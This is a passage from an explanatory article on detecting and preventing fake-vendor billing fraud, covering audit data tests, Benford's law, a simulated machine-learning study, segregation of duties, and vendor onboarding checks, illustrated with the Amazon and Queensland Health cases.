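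Addresses are hard to compare, though. Wolters Kluwer (2025), which sells audit software, notes that staff might enter the same address as "123 North Main Street" or "123 N. Main St.", which a search for exact duplicates would miss. A search that accepts similar spellings produces too many false positives. A fraudster can also avoid the test by using a post office box. The Arizona Auditor General therefore recommends searching for vendors with post office boxes or several addresses and reviewing the unusual ones by hand.

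Bank account numbers are easier to match because they have no spelling variants. An auditor can search for vendors paid into an employee's payroll account, and for several vendors that share one account. The second search finds a person who has invented more than one vendor, but it also finds duplicate records for one honest business. Neither search would have found SJR if Stanley had his wages paid into a different account from the one he opened for the business.

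Invoice numbers can show whether a vendor has other customers. An auditor sorts each vendor's invoices by number and looks for runs with no gaps. A business with many customers sends some of its invoices elsewhere, so any one customer normally sees gaps in the numbering. R. Consulting's invoices to Ambiva, numbered 1 to 4, would have stood out. But an honest contractor with a single client would produce the same pattern, and so would a vendor that numbers each customer's invoices separately. A search for unbroken runs would also have missed North Atlantic Supplies, which numbered its invoices irregularly.

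To find amounts just under an approval limit, the auditor counts the payments in a narrow band below it. With a $5,000 limit, this might mean all invoices from $4,500 to $4,999, grouped by vendor. SJR's $4,900 invoices would have formed an obvious cluster. The auditor can also add up invoices from the same vendor on the same day, since someone may have split a larger bill. Either pattern can be innocent, because honest staff sometimes split bills to avoid paperwork, and some vendors charge a fixed fee that happens to fall below the limit.

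Benford's law gives a broader test of amounts. It predicts how often each digit from 1 to 9 comes first in a set of numbers:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of amounts should start with 1, 9.7% with 4, and 4.6% with 9. The law holds for amounts that spread evenly over several powers of ten on a logarithmic scale. The distance from 1 to 2 on that scale is much greater than from 9 to 10, so more amounts start with 1 than with 9. An auditor compares the actual frequencies with the predicted ones and looks into any first digit that appears too often.

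This test gets weaker as the number of honest invoices grows. Suppose the advertising agency paid 10,000 honest invoices that followed Benford's law, plus 143 from SJR for $4,900 each. About 1,112 invoices would start with 4 instead of the expected 983, an excess of more than four standard deviations. With 100,000 honest invoices, the same fraud would produce an excess of only about 1.4 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Testing the first two digits would help in the larger set, where about 1,020 invoices would start with 49 instead of the expected 879, an excess of nearly five standard deviations. But real invoices don't follow the law exactly, and an honest consultant's monthly retainer of $4,900 would cause the same kind of excess.

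Auditors usually combine several such tests. The City of Tulsa's *Quarterly Risk Report* (2020) lists 14 for vendor records. The higher-risk ones check for vendors whose address matches an employee's, vendors with similar names, and vendor records modified and approved by the same person. The list also includes changes of address, which could mean that an outsider who matches no employee has taken over a real vendor's record.

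### How many of the alarms are false

Few organisations publish what happens after their tests flag a vendor, but some city auditors do. In *Citywide* (2024), the City Auditor's Office in Richmond, Virginia, compared 16,687 vendor payments with employee data. Thirty-three vendors matched employees' information, and the auditors found no conflict of interest in any of them.

Thirty-three false alarms are manageable for a city with 22,428 vendors in its database, and they don't prove that the test is useless. If 5% of such matches were real conflicts, an auditor would still have about an 18% chance of finding none in 33. The auditors might also have missed a well-hidden conflict.

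The same audit mentions 56 instances in the employee and vendor data that needed further review. The auditor referred only one of them to the city's Office of the Inspector General, and a referral is not a finding of fraud. It isn't clear whether the 56 instances overlap with the 33 matches.

Richmond's tests were more productive at finding mistakes. The auditor examined 1,990 invoices as potential duplicates and found that the city had paid 23 of them twice, for a total of about $34,646. The city had recovered seven other duplicate payments before the audit. Counting all 30, only 1.5% of the invoices examined were confirmed duplicates.

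Tests of individual vendor records also miss some payments. Richmond lets staff make one-time payments, such as refunds and jury fees, under a "Miscellaneous Vendor" label that bypasses the procurement process. The city's external auditors had reported this practice as a significant deficiency for six years. The City Auditor's Office tested 52 of these payments, focusing on recipients of at least 15 cheques or $25,000, and found no problems.

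Tulsa's comparison covered more than 96,000 vendor and employee records and detected no fraud. City of Tulsa Internal Auditing did not publish the number of matches, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The auditors did identify one reason employees might appear among the vendors: Tulsa reimbursed employees through accounts payable, and its vendor file did not distinguish those claiming expenses from those selling to the city. They recommended separate codes for reimbursements, which would remove these matches before anyone had to investigate them.

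The comparison also found almost 59,000 vendors with no invoices in five years. The auditors warned that a payment to one of these could go unnoticed. Someone could use such a record to revive a dormant vendor. Tulsa's purchasing department planned to suspend these records. In Richmond, 19% of active vendors had received no payment in 18 months.

Another approach is to check a small number of vendors more thoroughly. In San Diego County Office of Audits & Advisory Services' *AP Vendor Master File*, auditors chose 20 vendor accounts and traced their names and addresses to state company records, the county's employee directory or tax forms. This can find a fake vendor whose details match no employee's. But if only a handful of vendors among thousands are fake, a sample of 20 will probably miss them all unless the auditors have good reasons for choosing those accounts.

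### Machine learning on simulated frauds

Machine learning might reduce the false alarms by weighing many signs together, but only 17% of organisations in AFP's survey said they used AI against payments fraud. Others cited its cost or immaturity as reasons not to, or said they relied on existing controls or their banks.

*Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests several software methods for finding new hires and new vendors that have a hidden fraudulent link to an existing employee. The tests use simulated organisations, whose records link employees and vendors to bank accounts, addresses, phone numbers and other people, such as emergency contacts.

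A simple rule can find a vendor that uses an employee's bank account, but it will miss one whose account belongs to someone who shares a phone number with the employee. In tests by Chen and colleagues, machine learning helped mainly with these indirect links. They scored each method by average precision, which is close to 1 when a method ranks the fraudulent links above almost all the others. On indirect links, their best rules scored 0.000, while a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, scored 0.646 when given a count of the chains between each pair. On direct matches, such as a shared account, the rules did slightly better (0.650 compared with 0.603).

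The study also shows how simulated data can produce misleading results. In an early version, one neural network reached an average precision of 0.997. The researchers then discovered that their program had left traces when it planted the frauds, such as an extra emergency contact for the guilty employee. The networks had largely learned to recognise these traces. Even a model given only the pattern of links, with no information about approvals or declarations, could separate the frauds from innocent lookalikes almost perfectly.

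To fix this, the researchers paired every fraud with an innocent case that had the same pattern of links, such as a vendor who is paid into a relative's account but has declared the relationship. Models given only the links did no better than chance at telling the two apart. The remaining clues were in the control records, such as whether someone had filed a declaration on time or confirmed a change of bank details.

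In another test, 336 of 16,800 new hires and vendors (2%) were fraudulent. Each method chose 336 for review, and the table shows approximately how many of those were frauds.

| Method | Frauds found | Innocent parties reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted model using chains of links | 247 | 89 |
| Graph neural network, which passes information along the links | 234 | 102 |
| Rules written with knowledge of the simulated records | 202 | 134 |
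| Generic warning signs, counted equally | 80 | 256 |
| Search for chains of links, without control records | 62 | 274 |

The generic warning signs are probably closest to what an auditor would start with, and about three quarters of the parties they flagged were innocent. The people who wrote the better rules knew which records the simulation produced, an advantage no real auditor has.

These numbers don't predict how the methods would perform in a real company, because Chen and colleagues chose the rates themselves instead of estimating them from real cases. For example, they gave each relevant control record a 70% chance of looking suspicious for a fraud and a 15% chance for its innocent twin, and ensured that every fraud had at least one suspicious record. The models will do worse if real fraudsters forge their paperwork more carefully or if fraud is rarer than 2%. When the researchers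 adjusted the results to a fraud rate of 1%, average precision fell from 0.798 to 0.681 for the boosted model and from 0.155 to 0.091 for the generic signs.

Messy records would also make the chains harder to detect. In another test, the researchers broke 40% of the links to accounts, addresses and phone numbers, as inconsistent data entry might do. The boosted model's score on the longest chains dropped from 0.646 to 0.116, because one broken link is enough to lose the whole chain.

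The results also combine payroll and vendor fraud. Every party the models scored was new to its organisation, so the study can't show whether newness itself is a warning sign. The hidden links all lead to an employee, so there would be none to find for someone like Rimasauskas, who had no connection to anyone on the victims' payrolls.

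## How does separating duties stop a fake vendor, and when does it fail?

Data tests are used to find fake vendors that a company may already have paid. Segregation of duties is meant to stop them earlier by keeping any one person from both creating a false payment and concealing it. An employee who invents a vendor then has to get it past a colleague, who may refuse or ask questions.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, tells managers at federal agencies to separate the responsibilities for authorising transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling any related assets. This control is in GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, which replaced the 2014 edition and took effect with fiscal year 2026.

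### Which duties one person must not combine

The matrix below applies this principle to seven steps in paying a vendor. Creating a record includes changing one, for example by entering a new bank account, and approving a vendor includes approving such changes. An ✗ marks two duties that the same person must not hold together. A ○ marks a less dangerous pair, because most frauds would still have to pass other people's checks.

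| | Create record | Approve vendor | Order | Confirm receipt | Approve invoice | Release payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Request vendor** | ○ | ✗ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| **Create record** | | ✗ | ✗ | ○ | ✗ | ✗ |
| **Approve vendor** | | | ✗ | ○ | ✗ | ✗ |
| **Order** | | | | ✗ | ✗ | ○ |
| **Confirm receipt** | | | | | ✗ | ○ |
| **Approve invoice** | | | | | | ✗ |

Each ✗ corresponds to at least one fraud that becomes much easier when the same person has both duties.

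| Duties held by one person | What they could do |
|---|---|
| Request vendor, approve vendor | Propose an invented vendor and approve it themselves |
| Create record, approve vendor | Enter an invented vendor, or put their own bank account on a real vendor's record, with no second look |
| Create record, order | Issue orders to an invented vendor, so that its invoices have something to match |
| Create record, approve invoice | Enter an invented vendor and approve its bills |
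| Create record, release payment | Put their own account on a real vendor's record just before the payment run, then change it back |
| Approve vendor, order | Let their own company in and buy from it at a high price, as Lincoln did with limestone |
| Approve vendor, approve invoice | Approve an invented vendor that someone else has entered, then approve its bills |
| Approve vendor, release payment | Approve a false change of bank details and send money to the new account |
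| Order, confirm receipt | Order goods that never arrive and record them as delivered, as Hernandez did with fabric |
| Order, approve invoice | Agree an inflated price in return for a kickback, then approve the bill |
| Confirm receipt, approve invoice | Vouch for work that nobody did and approve the bill |
| Approve invoice, release payment | Pay a vendor twice and intercept the refund |

A list that rates duties in pairs can miss risky combinations of three. Requesting a vendor, ordering from it and releasing its payments get a ○ in every pairing. But someone with all three duties could propose their own company, order from it and pay it promptly, and only the people who approve the vendor and its invoices could object. Some ○ pairs are also riskier for services than for goods. The manager who requests a consultant usually also confirms that the work was done, because nobody else knows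 whether it was.

A fraudster can hold almost any of these duties. In the ACFE's survey, billing schemes appeared in 33% of frauds by finance staff, 32% of those by senior executives, and 30% each of those by accounting staff and purchasing staff.

### Why the second reviewer needs separate information

Dividing the duties helps only if the second person can notice what the first person got wrong or made up. Suppose a reviewer mistakenly approves 20% of the fake vendors they see. If a second reviewer is equally careful, and their mistakes have nothing to do with the first reviewer's, both will approve:

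0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4% of fake vendors

Now suppose that both reviewers read the same file, which the fraudster prepared. In 15% of cases the forgeries are good enough to convince anyone who relies on the file. In the other 85%, each reviewer makes independent mistakes, with probability m. For a single reviewer to approve 20% of fake vendors overall, as before:

0.15 + 0.85m = 0.20, so m ≈ 0.059

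The chance that both reviewers approve a fake vendor is then:

0.15 + 0.85m² ≈ 0.153

The second reviewer reduces failures from 20% to 15.3%, whereas an independent one would reduce them to 4%. More reviewers of the same file would hardly help, because the rate can't fall below 15%.

A less accurate second reviewer would stop more fake vendors if they used separate information. Suppose the second reviewer ignores the file and phones the business on a number they found themselves, but is careless enough to approve 30% of fake vendors. If the first reviewer approves 20% and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, only 6% of fake vendors get past both.

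| Who reviews 1,000 fake vendors | Fake vendors approved |
|---|---|
| One careful reader of the file | 200 |
| Two careful readers of the same file | 153 |
| Three careful readers of the same file | 150 |
| One careful reader and one careless but independent caller | 60 |
| Two careful and fully independent reviewers | 40 |

These rates are invented, and real reviewers probably fall between the two extremes. Having a second reviewer can also make both less careful. If two otherwise independent reviewers each approved 40% of fake vendors because they were counting on the other, together they would let through 16%, barely better than one careful person working alone.

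Separating duties can also fail when everyone in the company is honest. If an impostor emails new bank details, the clerk who enters them and the manager who approves the change may both rely on that email. Calling the vendor at a number the company already had gives one of them information that the impostor didn't supply.

Reviewers also need to be free to refuse approval. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, other staff approved Brandon's fake invoices, but she was their boss.

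### Two pairs of hands at Amazon

The Amazon fraud mentioned earlier exploited the same weakness. Kayricka Wortham was an operations manager at an Amazon warehouse in Smyrna, Georgia, from about August 2020 to March 2022. She supervised other staff and could approve both new vendors and their invoices, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia in *Mastermind of $10 million Amazon fraud scheme sentenced to 16 years*.

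Wortham asked her subordinates, who didn't know the vendors were fake, to enter their details into Amazon's vendor system. She then approved the vendors, which allowed them to submit invoices. She and her accomplices sent in invoices for goods and services that nobody had supplied, and she approved those too.

So a subordinate entered each new vendor and a manager approved it, which would have satisfied a rule that separated only those two duties. But the manager had also supplied the information being entered. The subordinates had no separate source to compare it with, and questioning it would have meant questioning their manager.

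Wortham requested the vendors, approved them and approved their invoices, which combined two of the matrix's forbidden pairs of duties. The subordinates only created the record, which gave them no control over the result. Prosecutors did not describe any purchase orders or delivery records, so it is unclear whether Amazon required a three-way match for these invoices.

The group submitted more than $10 million in false invoices, and Amazon paid about $9.4 million. *Jury convicts owner of Amazon delivery business for fraud schemes*, a later release from the same prosecutors, dates the fraud from about January to June 2022, so Amazon paid an average of nearly $1.6 million a month. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Woman sentenced after nearly $10M Amazon scam funds luxury lifestyle* reports over 1,000 invoices, so the average payment was less than $9,500 per invoice. The group created more than 30 fake companies,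 according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Ex-Amazon contractor gets 16 years in prison in $10M Atlanta fraud* (2026).

Wortham also had willing helpers. Demetrius Hines, whose job at Amazon was to prevent losses and monitor security risks, provided names and Social Security numbers for the fake vendor accounts. He had bought some of this stolen information from another man. A human resources assistant provided the names of relatives and associates. According to *Former Amazon employees plead guilty to $10 million fraud*, an earlier release, these people served as the vendors' supposed contacts. Anyone who checked whether a contact existed might therefore have found a real person.

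The fraud continued after Wortham left Amazon in March 2022. Prosecutors alleged in 2023 that an operations manager at another Amazon site, in Duluth, had also approved fake vendors and invoices, including after Wortham left. In their 2026 account, prosecutors still describe an unnamed second person at Amazon who approved fake vendors. If two managers were involved, a rule requiring two managers to approve each vendor might not have stopped the scheme.

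Requiring a second manager's approval would still have made the scheme harder to start. Wortham could deceive her subordinates without telling them anything, but she would have had to deceive a manager with the power to refuse, or recruit that manager and risk being reported. She did recruit several people, and prosecutors had charged seven by July 2023.

A judge sentenced Wortham to 16 years in prison and ordered her to repay $9,469,731.45. Her partner Brittany Hudson, who owned a company that delivered packages for Amazon, also received 16 years after a jury convicted her in March 2026.

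### Override and collusion

Override means using one's authority to get around a control, for example by ordering a clerk to skip it. Fraud examiners surveyed by the ACFE named override as the main control weakness in 19% of cases, compared with 33% for a lack of controls and 18% for a lack of management review. Override was about as common in frauds by ordinary employees as in those by managers or owners.

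The categories are hard to tell apart in practice. Wortham used an approval right Amazon had given her, so one examiner could say Amazon lacked a control. Another might say she overrode a control by using her subordinates, or that nobody senior enough reviewed her approvals.

Someone may also get around the controls through the software. An employee who moves from purchasing to accounts payable may keep their old access and end up with two duties that the company meant to separate. A database administrator might add a vendor without going through the usual steps. GAO therefore advises managers to update access rights promptly when people change jobs or leave, and to consider separating transaction processing from database management.

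In collusion, the people who are supposed to check one another work together. GAO writes that separating duties can reduce the risk of override but cannot remove it entirely, because employees may collude. In the probability example, if one of the two independent reviewers is the fraudster's accomplice, the failure rate rises from 4% back to 20%, and if both are, it is 100%.

The ACFE's figures show how common collusion is and how much money it involves:

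| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

The ACFE suggests that groups steal more partly because they are better at getting past controls. That is plausible, but a large fraud may also need more people, and a fraud that runs for years has more time to draw people in. The amounts stolen also overlap a lot. A quarter of lone fraudsters took more than $250,000, while a quarter of the larger groups took less than $65,000.

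These figures cover all types of occupational fraud. The ACFE names four types in which more than half of cases involved several perpetrators, and billing schemes are not among them. Many fake-vendor frauds are therefore probably committed by one person acting alone, and separating duties should help most in those cases.

Other employees were the most common accomplices in the survey, at 48%, followed by vendors at 29%. A company that separates every duty can therefore still overpay a real vendor that pays the company's buyer a kickback.

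### How much does separating duties reduce fraud?

Separating duties is widely recommended, but the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. Segregation of duties isn't one of the 18 controls in the ACFE's comparison of losses. Examiners blamed a third of the frauds on a "lack of internal controls", which may include failures to separate duties. The median loss in those cases was 43% higher than in the survey as a whole, but that figure doesn't show how much of the difference came from combined duties.

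Such comparisons don't establish cause either, for the same reasons as the data monitoring comparison. The survey also includes only organisations where someone committed a fraud, so it leaves out any company where separated duties deterred fraud altogether.

When victim organisations changed their controls after a fraud, 38% of examiners expected the changes to be extremely effective at preventing future frauds, and another 60% expected them to be somewhat effective. The ACFE did not check later whether these predictions were right.

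Purchasing records are more direct evidence than a written policy of whether a company keeps duties apart, because the system may let a clerk both enter and approve a vendor even when the policy forbids it. Process mining reconstructs each purchase from the system's event log, which typically records each action with the time and the user. An auditor can group the entries by vendor or order, list who performed each duty, and look for users who performed two duties that should be separate.

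In *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014) used procurement data from a leading global bank to show what process mining adds to an audit. One advantage, which the same researchers emphasise in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, is that the system records the log automatically and independently of the person being audited. An auditor who asks staff for their approval forms doesn't have that assurance.

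Another case study, *Process Mining of Event Logs* (2019), indicates that process mining can help auditors find weekend activity, purchases that took an unusual route, and staff involved in several violations. Identifying these staff could help auditors distinguish a clerk who once covered for a sick colleague from one who regularly does two people's jobs.

Jans said in a question-and-answer session published by the Conferences on Business Process Management that comparing a log with the prescribed process also turns up more deviations than auditors can inspect by hand. Auditors can check a sample, or use software to help sort harmless exceptions from real anomalies.

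A log can also make dependent reviewers look independent. For each of the Amazon vendors, the log would presumably have shown that a subordinate created the record and Wortham approved it, so an auditor looking for users who did both would have found nothing. A search for users who approved both a vendor and its invoices would have found Wortham, but only if the auditor treated that combination as a problem even though Amazon allowed it.

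Process mining can show whether people kept their duties apart, but not how much fraud this prevented. Measuring that would require comparing losses at similar companies with and without separated duties, or at the same companies before and after a change in how they divide duties. Even then, undiscovered fraud would distort the comparison, particularly if separating duties also made fraud easier to find.

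### When the company is too small

A company needs at least four people to satisfy the matrix. Creating records, approving vendors, ordering and approving invoices all conflict with one another, so each requires a different person. One workable arrangement is:

- One person creates vendor records and confirms receipts.
- Another approves vendors.
- Another places orders and releases payments.
- Another approves invoices and requests new vendors.

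With only four people, the one who orders must also release payments, because releasing payments conflicts with the duties of the other three. With a fifth person, the company could separate the two. But many small companies have just one bookkeeper and an owner to share these duties.

When managers don't have enough staff to separate duties, GAO tells them to design alternative controls. So does COSO, a committee that publishes a widely used framework for internal control. GAO generally prefers controls that prevent problems, but when managers can't put one in place, it tells them to strengthen and speed up the controls that detect problems afterwards.

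In a small company, the simplest alternative is for the owner to take over one or two of the duties. The owner could approve every new vendor and every change of bank details, and leave the rest to the bookkeeper. The owner could also compare the bank statement with the invoices each month. The statement should come directly from the bank, because a bookkeeper who is stealing could alter a copy.

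Three controls on the ACFE's list can partly make up for combined duties. They are much less common in organisations with fewer than 100 employees, where they would be most useful for this purpose.

| Control | Used by organisations with under 100 employees | Used by larger organisations | Median loss with control | Median loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 41% | 79% | $84,000 | $186,000 |
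| Surprise audits | 16% | 52% | $74,000 | $149,000 |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 8% | 32% | $65,000 | $128,000 |

The loss figures cover organisations of all sizes, and the controls may not have caused the differences. Still, each control could expose a fake vendor. A manager who reviews spending may notice payments to a consultant nobody has met. A surprise audit gives the bookkeeper no time to forge missing paperwork.

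Mandatory vacation helps expose fraud because someone else has to do the absent person's job, and many frauds need constant attention. Illness ended the scheme of the finance administrator who diverted suppliers' payments to her sister, and a mandatory two-week vacation might have ended it years earlier. Vacations work less well if the bookkeeper can log in from home, or if nobody does the work until they return.

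An owner's approval doesn't help if the owner doesn't compare the payments with the invoices, as happened with one of the co-founders at the administrator's company. An owner may also not know enough to judge a price, like the kitchen manufacturer who approved the inflated marketing quote.

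## What does checking a new vendor establish?

Vendor onboarding is the set of checks a company makes before it first pays a vendor. These checks are supposed to give the owner or manager who approves the vendor some evidence that it is genuine. Staff typically ask why the company needs the vendor, look up its registration and tax number, and screen it against sanctions lists. They then check its address and website, find out who owns its bank account, phone it, and approve the record. Many companies skip some of these steps.

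Most of the checks establish that a business exists and that its details match each other. A fraudster who registers a company and opens a bank account in its name can pass these checks, because none of them tests whether the company will supply what it bills for.

### The business need

The requester first explains why the company should buy from this vendor, and ideally someone else confirms the reason. This can stop purchases the company doesn't need, but an employee can use a real need to bring in their own company. The kitchen manufacturer whose marketing manager hired his wife's firm may well have needed better online marketing, since some of its competitors were paying for it. The Journal of Accountancy recommends asking for competing bids and having the finance department, rather than the manager who wants the vendor, investigate it.

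A vendor can meet a real need and still overcharge. In another case from the same article, the finance director of an eyeglasses retailer let a small law firm bill for more hours than it had worked, and split the proceeds with the firm's owner. The retailer had used the firm for years. An investigator found about $37,500 of overbilling in two years of emails, and the company had not kept older emails. A firm like this passes every onboarding check because only the hours on its bills are false.

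### Company registers in the UK and the US

A company register shows whether a legal entity with the vendor's name exists and, in many countries, who its directors are, but not whether the entity does any business. Lincoln's limestone company and Rimasauskas's imitation of Quanta were both registered.

The UK's company register, Companies House, used to publish directors' names without verifying their identities. Verification became mandatory on 18 November 2025, with a 12-month transition for people already in their roles. It covers directors, members of limited liability partnerships, and "people with significant control", who own or control a company. Companies House says the checks should help ensure that the people who set up, run and control companies are who they say they are.

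About 90% of live companies had complied with Companies House identity checks after the first year, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). By 11 November 2026, Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, or 82.94% of those on the register, leaving about 2.5 million unverified. An appointment is a role, so one person can hold several, according to Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year*.

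A buyer can't assume that a UK vendor's directors have all proved their identities. Companies House plans to add notes to the register where verification is overdue but had not given a start date by November, according to Market Business News' *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*. Mondaq's *Company Law* reports that checks on people who file documents for companies will not begin before November 2027.

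Penalties have been small so far. The first three directors convicted were fined £80 to £307. One had signed company accounts and taken part in board decisions, and verified her identity only about nine months after the deadline, according to Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions*.

It is too early to know how much vendor fraud the UK checks prevent. Companies House says that better detection has stopped more than 2,700 suspicious incorporations, but that doesn't show how many would have led to fraud. Verifying everyone on the register is estimated to be worth £210 million to £400 million a year, but that is the value of transparency, not a measurement of losses avoided.

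Verified names are most useful if the buyer compares them with its own staff. Lincoln was using his real name, so an identity check alone would not have exposed him as an officer of the limestone company, but a comparison with the payroll would have.

The US has moved in the opposite direction. The Corporate Transparency Act became law in 2021 to combat crime committed through anonymous shell companies. It led to a rule that required tens of millions of businesses to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, from January 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). On August 11, 2026, FinCEN announced a final rule that permanently ends the requirement for US companies and US persons. It also said it would delete the information they had already reported.

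Some foreign companies registered to do business in the US must still report their non-US owners. Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that these companies might avoid reporting by forming a US entity. States can also have their own rules, such as New York's disclosure law for foreign limited liability companies (Mondaq, *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule*). The federal Corporate Transparency Act remains in force, so a future administration could restore the wider reporting requirement (National Law Review, *Corporate Transparency Act Update*).

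The rule makes little direct difference to vendor checks, because FinCEN's database was never open to the public. Accounts payable staff could not have used it to look up a vendor's owners. They still have to ask the vendor or search state registers, many of which don't list owners.

### Tax numbers and the Queensland Health fraud

To check a tax number, staff compare the vendor's name and number with official records. US companies can often do this through the Internal Revenue Service's TIN Matching programme, and anyone can look up an Australian Business Number online. A match shows that the name and number belong together. A shell company with its own number will pass, and so will an impostor who gives a real vendor's name and number.

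The check is also only as reliable as the record staff look at. The Crime and Misconduct Commission's *Fraud, financial management and accountability in the Queensland public sector* (2013), the official report on a fraud at the Australian state's health department, describes how Hohepa Morehu-Barlow, a finance officer, got around the check. He stole A$16.69 million in 65 payments over about four years, using two payees.

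The first payee, Muse Business Inspiration, was a real business registered to Barlow's neighbours. Under the department's procedure, one officer prepared the form for a new vendor and another authorised it. The Muse form had no address and no business-number search attached, but Barlow signed it as authorising officer. He authorised the first payment the next day.

Seven payments to Muse, totalling about A$77,000, went into the neighbours' joint bank account. Police found much of this money soon moved to Barlow's account. One neighbour said Barlow could have obtained their online banking details while looking after their apartment. Barlow said the neighbours knew nothing about the fraud.

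Muse might therefore have passed even a careful check of its registration and bank account, because the business existed and the account belonged to its owners. Phoning the neighbours would have been more useful, since they could have said they had never billed the department.

In September 2008, Barlow set up a second payee, Healthy Initiatives and Choices (HIC), a trading name registered to him at his home address. He prepared and authorised the set-up form himself, and attached a printout of a business-number search. Someone appears to have altered the printout to show HIC's name where Barlow's should have been. An invoice submitted with the form was dated two days before HIC's business number was registered.

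The department paid HIC A$33,000 three days after Barlow submitted the form. By the end of 2011, HIC had received about A$16.6 million in 58 payments. Barlow later told investigators that "a simple ABN search would have stopped this in the beginning".

A colleague finally made that search in December 2011, after coming across an A$11 million payment to HIC while investigating an overspent budget. He checked the business register and found that the name belonged to Barlow. The business number was real, so a system that tested only whether it was valid would have accepted HIC. Someone had to look at the register and recognise the owner as an employee.

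The department had begun comparing vendor and employee records before it discovered the fraud, but the comparison missed HIC. The vendor name was false, the bank account was not the one Barlow used for his salary, and he had written his address differently in the two records. The department now searches for similar addresses as well as identical ones. iTnews' *Qld Health boosts data matching following fraud* reports that the department looks for suspicious vendor records every day.

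### Sanctions lists, addresses and websites

Sanctions screening compares the names of a vendor and its known owners with government lists of people and organisations that companies must not deal with. A clear result means that staff found none of those names on the lists. It is almost no evidence that a vendor is real, because governments don't usually list people for sending false bills to their employers. A listed person could also hide behind a company whose owners the buyer doesn't know.

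An address check can show that a place exists and is a plausible location for the business, but not that the vendor operates there. Registered addresses can be unreliable. *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register*, a UK government announcement, reports the removal of 151,000 company addresses since March 2024 to protect people from identity hijacking. A buyer who looks up an address might find a real home or office whose occupant has never heard of the vendor.

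A website is also weak evidence that a vendor is real, since the kitchen manufacturer's marketing manager gave his shell company an impressive one. A missing website can be more informative, particularly for a business that would normally advertise its services.

FM magazine's *Common internal control lapses made worse by manipulation* (2021) describes a fraud, with the names and some details changed, that a web search might have stopped. Dorinne, the head of the legal department at "PharmaCo", and an accomplice set up a bogus law firm called LawCo. She gave the vendor records team all the documents it required, including a company registration and a bank account confirmation, and the team added LawCo to the vendor file without asking questions.

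Dorinne then needed someone to approve the spending. She told Jen, the chief executive's assistant, that he had asked her to hire LawCo to assess possible acquisitions in Asia Pacific. Dorinne had overheard that he was about to travel there, which made the story more believable. She said the plan was confidential and recommended that Jen not discuss it with anyone, even the chief executive.

The chief executive disliked approving invoices, so he had given Jen his system access to do it for him. An assistant in the legal department created a purchase order for just under $50,000 without asking for a contract. Jen approved the order and later the invoice. Dorinne repeated the scheme with invoices of $97,000 and $103,000, bringing the total to about $250,000.

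PharmaCo had checked a registration document and bank details, and different people had created and approved the order. But all of the company's information about LawCo came from Dorinne. Nobody searched for LawCo online, where they would have found no trace of it. Asking the chief executive would have been a better test than an online search, because a more careful fraudster could have built a website. The fraud came to light when external auditors picked the third invoice for their sample and the chief financial officer asked the chief executive about it.

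### Who owns the bank account

A bank letter or statement, if genuine, can show that an account exists and whose name is on it. Getting this information from the bank is safer than getting it from the vendor. Name-to-account matching does this by comparing the name the payer enters with the one the receiving bank has on file.

The UK's bank account name check, Confirmation of Payee, began in 2020. When someone sets up a payee, the bank reports that the name matches, closely matches or doesn't match, or that it couldn't be checked. A payer can usually go ahead despite a mismatch, so the warning only helps if somebody acts on it.

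The EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required euro-area banks to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, since October 2025. Banks in other EU countries have until July 2027. Companies normally pay vendors in batches, and a business that submits payments this way can opt out of the service. A company that opts out therefore needs to check the name when it adds the account to the vendor file.

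The US has no nationwide name-matching check that every bank must offer. A receiving bank can generally process a transfer by account number alone, even if the name is wrong. Companies can buy account-validation services, which compare a vendor's account details with data from participating banks. Some companies send a tiny deposit and ask the vendor to report the amount, but a correct answer only shows that someone can see the account's transactions.

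In 2026, Nacha, which governs the ACH network for direct bank payments in the US, began requiring risk-based monitoring for fraud, according to AFP. The new rules applied to larger participants from March and to the rest from June. Monitoring may pick up an unusual payment, but the rules don't require the bank to confirm that the account belongs to the vendor.

Name matching should work best against an impostor who puts their own account number on a real vendor's record. The bank would probably have reported a mismatch when the finance administrator replaced a supplier's account with her sister's. But Rimasauskas opened accounts in the name of the vendor he was imitating, so those accounts could have matched. An employee's shell company with its own account would match too.

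Honest vendors can also fail a name check, for example when a designer bills under a trading name but has a bank account in her own name. If this happens often, staff may get used to ignoring mismatches. It is unclear how much vendor fraud these checks prevent. A fall in fraud after they were introduced wouldn't settle the question, because fraudsters can switch to accounts with matching names and banks may improve other defences at the same time.

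### Calling the vendor back

In a call-back, staff confirm a request by phoning a number they obtained independently of it, because a number in the request may be the fraudster's own. One respondent to AFP's survey described a fraudster who posed as a client and sent new bank details. Staff tried to confirm the details by calling the number in the fraudster's email. The company avoided a loss only because its system failed to update the details correctly, and a later wire transfer bounced back from an account that couldn't accept wires.

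For an existing vendor, staff can take the phone number from an old record or an invoice they have already paid. They have neither for a new vendor, so they have to find a number elsewhere, such as on the website of a business they already know to be real. If the vendor is a shell company, the number on its website will reach the fraudster.

The table shows how each scheme would probably fare if staff did the checks properly. "Caught" means that the check should expose the fraud.

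| Scheme | Registration and tax number | Name on bank account | Call to an independent number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's registered shell company | Passes, unless staff recognise the owner | Passes | Passes, because the employee or an accomplice answers |
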